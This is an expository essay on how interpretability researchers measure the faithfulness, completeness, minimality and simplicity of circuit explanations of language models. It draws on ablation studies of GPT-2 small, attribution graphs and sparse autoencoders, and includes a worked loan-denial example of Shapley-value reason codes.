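The argument from the eight measures is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues include a measure in their scheme only if its assessment uses only the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This excludes tests that look at activations or retrain the model, so the shared standard is partly a result of the selection. As an example of a rival concept, they give an account that requires the model's internal computation to run through the explanation. That is close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, and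 many researchers hold it. If we said these researchers were merely attributing a more detailed claim to the explanation, almost any dispute over a concept would count as a difference in specification. There may therefore still be rival concepts of faithfulness for circuits and algorithms.

Measurement error is also hard to rule out. Deleting words can leave a garbled text, and the model's score may reflect the garbling more than the missing information. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or part of the measurement, and say the answer may depend on the setting and the method.

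### A refused loan

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but does not prescribe a method for choosing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method, and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

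Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference between the two scores among factors such as credit history. To find a factor's share, the researchers switch the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, and average that factor's effect over every possible order. This is a version of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

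Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high utilisation (heavy use of available credit) add 4 to the score when they occur together, and nothing otherwise. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. If the factors are added one at a time, history comes after utilisation in half of the possible orders and gets the whole 4. It gets nothing in the other half, so its average share is 2. Utilisation also gets 2, by the same calculation.

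| Factor | Share of the score | Fall in score if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons therefore lists delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either history or utilisation would lower the score more than correcting either listed factor. If the reported utilisation were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

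Ranking the factors by the last column doesn't solve the problem. A notice based on that ranking would name history and utilisation, but correcting both lowers the score by only 4 in total. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers it by 5.5, and correcting utilisation and delinquency lowers it by 7. Shanklin and colleagues also point out that some penalties apply if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so a ranking by individual effects assigns no effect to either. The same problem arises in patching experiments with Heimersheim and Nanda's two components, either of which is enough for a third.

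The purpose of the notice settles some of this. The notice should explain why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving them, so the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold. One of the regulator's example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each variable. How to treat interactions remains unsettled. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but if the aim is to help applicants find errors, there is a case for naming the factors whose correction would make a big difference.

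### Choosing what to ablate in a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives, so they have to decide what to put in place of the missing activations. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the Mary and John sentences recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the recipient's name, calculated as

100 × (average score gap with only the circuit intact) / (average score gap in the full model).

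*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that affect a faithfulness score. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths; what value to substitute; and which token positions to alter. They also choose whether the experiment destroys a signal or restores one, and whether it changes the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. Miller and colleagues then retested the same circuit under several variations.

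| Variation | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Substitute activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower (statistically clear only when ablating components) |
| Ablate at every token position, not only outside those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the average activation | Higher |
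| Use only sentences that mention the giver first | Higher than for those that mention the recipient first |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The median was well above 100% when they ablated connections and kept to the circuit's token positions, the version they think best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed. A score above 100% means the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

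The order of averaging can greatly change the result. Suppose the full model's score gap is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 1.75/2.05, or about 85%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%. With the second method, any sentence on which the full model barely prefers either name can dominate the average. Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores varied widely even within the middle half of the sentences, so a circuit that does well on average may fit many individual sentences badly.

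Shanklin and colleagues did not write about circuits, but their three sources help to sort these variations. The number of sentences used to compute the average activation seems to be a source of measurement error, since a larger sample estimates the same average more precisely. Whether to ablate components or connections depends on the claim, and Miller and colleagues say that researchers who specify a circuit as connections should test it by ablating connections. The substituted value is also part of the claim, and the clearest evidence for this comes from a network whose algorithm is already known.

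That network is a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it gives an attention head each character's position, which is the same for every input. Substituting activations from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Substituting zeros destroys the position information, so the connection has to stay in. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that relied on activations from other inputs, but it graded them against the circuit defined by substituting zeros, and they failed to recover it fully. Miller and colleagues took versions of the algorithms that worked on connections and graded them against the circuit defined by substituting activations from other inputs. All three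 recovered it perfectly.

The correct circuit for this network therefore depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task. For GPT-2 small, Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros when researchers want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and with averages when they take that for granted and want to know how the model picks "Mary".

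The accuracy of a fully ablated model also depends on which activations are substituted. In another of their tests, a model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With average activations substituted throughout, the model is right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. Its accuracy falls to 0% when the activations come from an athlete in a different sport, because they point to a wrong answer.

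### Reading a normalised score

Many researchers now correct for this by measuring a circuit against the fully ablated model:

normalised faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty)),

where *m* is some measure of the behaviour, such as the score gap, and "empty" means that they have ablated everything. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the full model. It is tempting to read the score as the percentage of the behaviour that the circuit explains, but nothing keeps it between 0 and 1.

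Hanna and Mueller (2024) got faithfulness scores far outside the usual range in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied garden-path sentences, which suggest one reading at first and may turn out to have another. If a sentence begins "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" begins a new clause. Their circuits consist of features from sparse autoencoders, and *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the two continuations.

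| Model | Sentences like "After the politician signed the bill" | Sentences like "The guitarist knew the song" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 3.48 (65 features) | 0.20 (155 features) |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.23 (182 features) | 0.07 (179 features) |

The score of 3.48 means that the circuit's gap, measured from the empty circuit, was about three and a half times as large as the full model's. Hanna and Mueller think they missed many of the features that reduce the gap. Suppose four components add +2, +2, +1 and −3 to the gap, for a total of 2, and the empty model has no gap. A circuit with all three positive components scores 5/2 = 2.5. A circuit with just one of the +2 components scores exactly 1, even though it leaves out the −3, the strongest component in the model. Any circuit that scores above 1 is therefore missing something, and one that scores exactly 1 may be too.

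The order of averaging may also have contributed. Hanna and Mueller's formula takes the ratio for each sentence before averaging. They had only 24 sentences of each type, so a few sentences with a small gap in the full model could have distorted the result.

At the other extreme, a score of 0.07 means that the circuit recovered only 7% of the gap, even though Hanna and Mueller included every feature in Gemma's first three layers, so most of the mechanism is missing. But the features they found are still relevant. When they turned down the features that detect subjects and turned up those that detect objects, Gemma's preference between the two continuations reversed. The probability of the one it had favoured fell to about one in a billion, and the probability of the other rose from 0.000005 to 0.004. Changing random features did not have this effect. The intervention was crude, and Hanna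 and Mueller suspect that it made some third continuation likelier than either. Still, it supports the claim that these features influence the choice, which is weaker than the claim that they account for it. To bring the scores close to 1, they needed many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, more than they could label by hand.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later work has separated some of the quantities that researchers had been calling faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, observe that some studies look for the parts of a model that improve its performance on a task, while others look for every part that affects the behaviour, for better or worse. They give each goal its own measure. If *f*(*k*) is the normalised score of a circuit containing a share *k* of the model's connections, then

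circuit performance ratio = ∫₀¹ *f*(*k*) d*k*

circuit–model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*.

Circuits score better with a higher ratio on one measure and with a distance closer to zero on the other. At a single circuit size, a ratio of 3.48 therefore looks excellent and 0.07 looks terrible. By distance, 0.07 is better, because it is 0.93 away from the full model's ratio of 1 and 3.48 is 2.48 away. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) defines faithfulness by a formula that also penalises circuits that outperform the model, 1 − |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|/*F*(*M*), where *F*(*M*) is the model's performance and *F*(*C*) is the circuit's. A circuit with 3.48 times the model's performance would score −148%.

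*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports the distance only in an appendix, arguing that it penalises methods for correctly finding components with a negative effect. For example, with the four invented components, a method that ranks them by the size of their effect picks the −3 first, which gives a score of −1.5 and a distance of 2.5. A method that overlooks the −3 and picks a +2 gets a distance of zero. The objection seems right for very small circuits, and it matters because Mueller and colleagues intended the distance to favour methods that find strong effects of either sign. The two measures need not conflict in practice. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used both, and one entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), reports the best result on each after combining several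 search methods.

Faithfulness still has no standard formula. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a normalised score but averages before dividing, so that single sentences don't dominate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the divergence between the circuit's next-token probabilities and the full model's, and lists sufficiency, necessity and size separately. A perfect score is therefore 1 in the first paper and 0 in the second.

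Newer experiments also suggest that the choice of ablation method matters less in some settings than Miller and colleagues' results might imply. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model doing addition in which every answer is one too high. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one restored ordinary addition every time with all three ablation methods tested, an effect so large that the choice of method could make little difference.

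*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the Mary and John task to look for GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when other heads are disabled. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the substituted value. A conditional ranking designed to expose backups scored between 0.941 and 0.974. At least for this purpose, much of the apparent sensitivity to the substituted value came from ablating heads one at a time. But this only tests how well the rankings find heads, and doesn't show that faithfulness scores for whole circuits are now stable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relied on mean ablation after early experiments in which even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy.

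Recent studies also compare circuits with controls. Each of the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat all 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but random sets are easy to beat. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Ablating circuits made of attention heads and MLPs usually did more damage than ablating random sets. Yet with one search method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the circuit for a different task. With another search method, the difference was 5.4 points. Their conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation, so the substituted value wasn't the problem here. The search method mattered more. On a scale from 0 for no shared components to 1 for identical circuits, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped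 by 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

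## Completeness and minimality: leaving nothing out and nothing extra in

A circuit can closely reproduce a network's behaviour but omit part of the mechanism or include components that do nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether their circuit for the Mary and John sentences was complete and minimal as well as faithful.

### Three tests of one circuit

Let *M* be the full network and *C* the circuit. *F*(*C*) is the average score gap between the recipient's name and the giver's when researchers ablate everything outside *C*, and *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit with a set of components *K* ablated too. Wang and colleagues define the criteria as follows:

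- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| is small for every subset *K* of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* of the circuit's other components for which |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large.

A circuit is complete if removing components from it has the same effect as removing them from the whole network. It is minimal if every component affects its behaviour, though the effect of some may appear only after others have been removed.

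Each of the circuit's 26 heads (out of 144 in the model) matters only at certain positions in the text, so the circuit uses just 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and position. These were its scores in 2022:

| Test | Result | Share of the full gap of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Difference of 0.46 | 13% |
| Completeness, removing random subsets or whole groups of heads | Small differences | Small |
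| Completeness, searching for the worst subset | Difference of up to 3.09 | 87% |
| Minimality | Every head makes some difference | At least 1% |

The search added heads to *K* one at a time, each chosen to increase the difference between the circuit and the network. The resulting subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues usually could not make sense of them. They acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete by their own definition.

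They also tested a smaller circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the Negative Name Mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Its score differed from the full network's by only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it beats the 26-head circuit. It did much worse on completeness when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, but when they searched for the worst subset to remove, both circuits differed from the full network by similarly large amounts. The evidence that the larger circuit is more complete therefore comes only from the easier tests.

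Researchers still use the task as a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because researchers can compare new findings with the known circuit.

### Two redundant heads

The reason for testing completeness is easiest to see with two redundant heads, A and B. Suppose that either head alone produces the full score gap of 3, that both together also produce 3, and that the gap is 0 without them. (Components normally contribute by addition, so something has to prevent a total of 6. A later component might cap the effect at 3, or B might stay silent while A is working.)

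| Heads ablated | Network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | Not in the circuit | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | Not in the circuit | 0 |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, but removing A lowers the circuit's gap to 0 and leaves the network's at 3, so its incompleteness score is 3, the largest possible in this example. The circuit with both heads matches the network in every row. It is also minimal, although removing either head alone changes nothing. Once B is gone, removing A lowers the gap from 3 to 0, and the same is true of removing B once A is gone. This is why the definition of minimality lets researchers remove other components first.

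GPT-2 small's backup heads create a similar situation. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover heads at once, the score gap fell by only 5%. They added the eight strongest backups to the circuit. They suspect the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours networks that can work without them.

In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván call whether to include such backups in a complete circuit a debatable design decision. Someone who wants to predict what happens after an intervention needs to know about the backups. Someone who asks why the network answered "Mary" on an ordinary run may not need to, if the backups did nothing on that run. The table is the same whether B always works alongside A or starts only when A fails, so the criterion cannot distinguish these cases, and a researcher would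 have to look at B's activations to find out which it is.

Redundancy also affects how researchers find circuits, because breaking a component and restoring it can give different results, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of two components feeding a third. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats the two components as an OR gate if either is enough and an AND gate if both are needed, and includes a third type called ADDER. It combines breaking and restoring components so that the circuit includes all three types and researchers can tell them apart.

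Under the formal criterion, a circuit can even be incomplete because it has an extra part, as Niels and Iván show with a network of three components. One component does the task perfectly by itself. The other two always output +1 and −1, which cancel, but if only one of them is present, the answer is completely wrong. A circuit made of the first component and the +1 component is "incomplete" because it performs worse than the full network, and removing the +1 component makes it complete. This happens because the criterion includes faithfulness as the special case in which *K* is empty, so any mismatch with the network counts as incompleteness.

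### Why completeness is hard to check

A circuit with 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and a full test of completeness would have to ablate each one in both the circuit and the network. Every additional component doubles the number. Circuits specified by their connections are often much larger, and one with 100 connections has about 10³⁰ subsets. Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of subsets, which can show that a circuit is incomplete but can't prove that it is complete.

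A clever algorithm might avoid checking every subset, but it would still have limits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse several such problems for networks made only of MLPs. The closest to a completeness test is circuit robustness, the problem of deciding whether the network's output on a given input stays the same when any *k* or fewer neurons in a given set are removed. This problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as the set grows, though it is manageable for small sets.

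Finding circuits is also computationally hard. Deciding whether a network contains a circuit below a given size that reproduces its output on one input is NP-complete, and requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem even harder. The problem is hard even for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of guaranteed approximation. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had already proved that finding the smallest working part of a network of threshold neurons, which fire when their input is large enough, is hard.

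These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also find that some weaker requirements are easy to meet. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network with two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its components are *v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, and *v*₆ = 0, where ⊕ means "exclusive or". The output combines all six components with ⊕. Two equal terms cancel, so the output always equals *x*₂.

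| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | A circuit that reaches this grade but no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | *v*₁ |

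The circuit with *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ shows why removing components one at a time isn't enough. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but *v*₂ and *v*₃ cancel, so removing both leaves a circuit that still works. In a network with *n* components, the number of faithfulness tests needed to find a quasi-minimal circuit grows with the logarithm of *n*, while the number needed to find a locally minimal one grows with *n*². Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular search algorithm, which discards components one at a time whenever doing so barely changes the behaviour, is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why its circuits often look convincing but still contain superfluous parts.

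### What statistical tests can show

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, start from properties that an ideal circuit would have and check whether the data contradict them. This avoids searching through subsets.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the network should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, how well the rest of the network does on an input should be statistically unrelated to how well the full network does on it.
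- Minimality: removing a connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get examples of irrelevant connections, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into networks and four that researchers had found in trained networks. The four from trained networks handle the Mary and John sentences, repeated sequences of text, variable names in Python function documentation, and years that must come after a starting year.

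| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Mary and John circuit fails this minimality test even though it passed Wang and colleagues' version. Shi and colleagues test connections instead of heads, and they don't remove other parts of the circuit first, so a redundant connection looks unnecessary. They could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for later years, with little effect on faithfulness.

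The independence test comes closest to a test of completeness. It would reject the circuit with only head A, since B still does the whole task after A is removed. But it removes the whole circuit at once, so it can miss a backup that relies on part of the circuit. Suppose the network needs a third head, D, together with either A or B. If the circuit consists of A and D, removing both leaves B, which can do nothing alone, so the circuit passes. Removing only A would reveal the omission, because the network could still do the task with B and D, while the circuit would have only D and fail.

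The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the network but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly lower therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest passes. The failures in the table are more informative than the passes, because a circuit can pass when there are too few data to show that it falls short of the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit.

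They also compare circuits with random ones. The Mary and John circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is far from arbitrary, though not ideal. A similar comparison for removal was puzzling, because removing this circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they substituted activations from altered sentences. The pattern disappeared when they substituted zeros, which again shows how sensitive these scores are to the choice of ablation.

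Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove, rather than estimate statistically, that a circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the network's. The proof can cover every input in a continuous region, or every value that the ablated activations could take over such a region. This gives much stronger assurance than testing a sample of inputs, but so far they have done it for vision models that are standard in verification research, not for language models.

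### Two other meanings of completeness

For feature attributions, completeness usually means that the contributions add up to the output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*₀),

where φᵢ is the contribution of feature *i*, *s* is the model's score, *x* is the input and *x*₀ is a baseline such as an empty text. Integrated gradients, an attribution method from 2017, satisfies this equation by design. So does the Shapley value, which is why the four shares in the refused loan add up to the whole difference in score.

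An attribution can be complete in this sense and still omit something important, because the shares can add up to the whole effect even when some of them are wrong. In the example with two redundant heads, the Shapley value gives 1.5 to each, for a total of 3. Giving 3 to A and 0 to B also adds up to 3, but it leaves out B's role, as the circuit with only A does.

A third meaning comes from the attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025. An attribution graph traces how a model produced its output on one prompt. It relies on transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to label. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation for a software package, explains that the graph records the direct effects of features, input tokens and error nodes on other features and on the output. Error nodes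 represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on these error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged so that influential nodes count for more. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through an error node. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from tokens and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because an error node anywhere on a path excludes the whole path.

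| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer (features can write to several layers) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two types are almost equally complete, but their replacement scores differ widely. Path length seems to account for most of the difference, since 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is about 0.60 and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is about 0.40.

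However, shorter paths can omit steps in the model's computation. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merged into the first layer. If the model really does reinforce the idea of Copenhagen layer by layer, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the process without lowering its scores. Neither score is measured by removing parts of the model, so neither can reveal a backup that was inactive on the prompt. A graph can therefore have a completeness score close to 1 and still fail Wang and colleagues' test.

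Researchers usually prune these graphs before reading them. In one example, reducing a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70, and a further cut to 27 nodes lowered it to 0.58.

### Is minimality a kind of simplicity?

Pruning makes a graph simpler and less complete, which suggests that minimality is a form of simplicity. Hadad and colleagues' definitions support this view. They cite the common convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret, and they apply minimality only to circuits that pass a test of faithfulness, favouring the smaller ones. If an extra component made a circuit inaccurate, one might expect the circuit to fail that test.

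There is also a good case for treating minimality as part of accuracy. Including a head in a circuit usually implies that the behaviour depends on it, and if the head contributes nothing to the behaviour, that claim is false. The full network is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit of itself, so without minimality researchers would have no grounds for rejecting the claim that every component matters. Wang and colleagues used minimality to check that they had not interpreted irrelevant heads. They had to run experiments to apply it, whereas they could have counted the circuit's parts without running the network.

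The two redundant heads show that these views use the same name for different criteria. If a circuit counts as faithful whenever it produces a gap of 3, the circuit with only A is cardinally minimal in Hadad and colleagues' sense. The circuit with both heads isn't quasi-minimal, because removing either one leaves a faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues' definition allows both heads. Choosing the smallest circuit here is a preference for simplicity, since it leaves out part of what the network can do, while whether each head ever makes a difference is a fact about the network. The conflict disappears if faithfulness also requires the circuit to match the network after every ablation, since the circuit with only A then fails.

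Even so, Wang and colleagues' definition doesn't fully capture accuracy. In Niels and Iván's example, the circuit that includes the cancelling +1 and −1 passes all three tests, because removing either one alone ruins the answer. The circuit without the pair also passes. If researchers treat the pair as a single component, the larger circuit is no longer minimal, even though the network hasn't changed. Niels and Iván conclude that researchers should test subsets instead of single components, but this again leaves too many subsets to check. The larger circuit isn't obviously inaccurate, either. The pair is superfluous in an explanation of the output, but it belongs in a full description of the computation because the network does compute +1 and −1.

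An explanation can be minimal in the accuracy sense and still be long. Hanna and Mueller needed thousands of features to account for Gemma's behaviour on garden-path sentences, and every one of them may matter. The number of components needed also depends on the behaviour. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) look for the part of a given size that best approximates the whole model's output. They find that a small part, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, but matching the rest of the distribution takes more components.

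Researchers also have to decide how small an effect must be before they ignore it. Some heads in the Mary and John circuit contribute little more than 1% of the score gap. Removing one of these would make the circuit smaller and slightly less accurate, and whether that is an improvement depends on how a researcher weighs simplicity against accuracy.

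## Simplicity: what is being counted

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define three measures of simplicity, but researchers may also mean how much work an explanation takes to use, or how easily people understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the choice of measure an open question for interpretability.

### Five notions of simplicity

- Parsimony (the number of parts, such as heads, connections or active features) rewards explanations with few parts, however complicated each part is.
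- Description length (the number of bits in a fixed code) rewards parts that are easy to specify, so a part chosen from a long list costs more than one chosen from a short list.
- Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation) rewards any pattern a program can exploit, including patterns no reader would notice.
- Computational cost (the number of steps it takes to use the explanation, for example to predict an output) rewards shortcuts.
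- Ease of understanding (how readily a given reader can grasp and apply the explanation) rewards familiar concepts, so it changes with the reader.

Parsimony, the number of entities in an explanation, is the easiest measure of simplicity to calculate but the least clear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that people can disagree about what counts as one entity, and that an intricate entity adds as much to the count as a trivial one. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 parts if each attention head counts as one, but far fewer if each group of heads does.

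Measuring simplicity by the amount of computation an explanation requires can conflict sharply with measuring it by length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the amount of computation to judge compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a bound on a network's performance without checking every input. The instruction "run the network on every input and count the correct answers" takes one line to write, but it requires the exhaustive check that compact proofs avoid.

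Two dictionaries show how the notions come apart. Suppose that two sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations equally well. Dictionary P has 1,024 entries, and 10 are active on a typical input. Dictionary Q has about a million (2²⁰), and 8 are active. Picking one entry out of 1,024 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and picking one out of a million takes 20. Naming the active entries therefore costs

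P: 10 × 10 = 100 bits

Q: 8 × 20 = 160 bits.

A full description also includes the strength of each active entry. If a strength takes *B* bits, the totals are 10(10 + *B*) bits for P and 8(20 + *B*) for Q, so Q is shorter only if *B* is more than 30. With a more realistic 7 bits, P takes 170 and Q takes 216. The reader also needs a copy of the dictionary, and Q is 1,024 times as long as P, but the dictionary is sent only once, so its length matters less as the number of inputs grows.

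| Notion | Which dictionary is simpler | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | Q, for a single input | 8 active entries instead of 10 |
| Description length | P | 100 bits to name the active entries instead of 160 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Possibly a near tie | If Q had one entry for each ordered pair of P's entries, a short loop could generate Q from P |
| Computational cost | P for finding the active entries, Q for adding them up | A standard autoencoder checks every entry, but then adds only the active ones |
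| Ease of understanding | Depends on the reader | Q has fewer labels to read per input, but a million labels to learn or look up |

Other sciences have the same difficulty: Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's by some measures and not by others.

### Description length and sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to keep the number of active entries low, which is a form of parsimony. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing between autoencoders by description length instead. They imagine someone sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts. The first part lists the active entries and their strengths for each input, and the second is the decoder that turns these lists back into activations. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough inputs the lists account for nearly all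 of the cost. For each input, that cost is at most about

*L*₀(*B* + log₂ *D*),

where *L*₀ is the number of active entries, *D* is the size of the dictionary and *B* is the number of bits per strength. Among the autoencoders whose error is below a chosen limit, they prefer the one with the shortest description.

They illustrate the formula with activations from one layer of GPT-2, using 7 bits per strength:

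| Description | Active entries | Entries to choose from | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | About 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but they got that figure by multiplying 7 by log₂ *D*, whereas their formula adds the two. With the correction, the same description is still the shortest, but its lead is smaller and the giant lookup table moves from last place to second. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two descriptions lose nothing.

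In their main experiment, they trained autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits, all to about the same error, and compared the dictionary entries. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries with few active entries learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimising only the number of active entries would have favoured the near-copies of whole digits.

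The same reasoning applies to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad entry with several narrow ones, such as dozens of entries for the letter "P" in different contexts. Suppose that concepts A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. One dictionary has an entry for each. Another has three entries: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". If an entry is active on a fraction *p* of inputs, saying whether it is active takes an average of

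*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

Adding this up over the entries gives the following averages per input.

| A and B occur together on | Active entries, unsplit | Active entries, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (as by chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Counting active entries favours splitting in both rows. Description length favours it only when A and B often occur together, which matches the intuition that a common combination should have its own entry.

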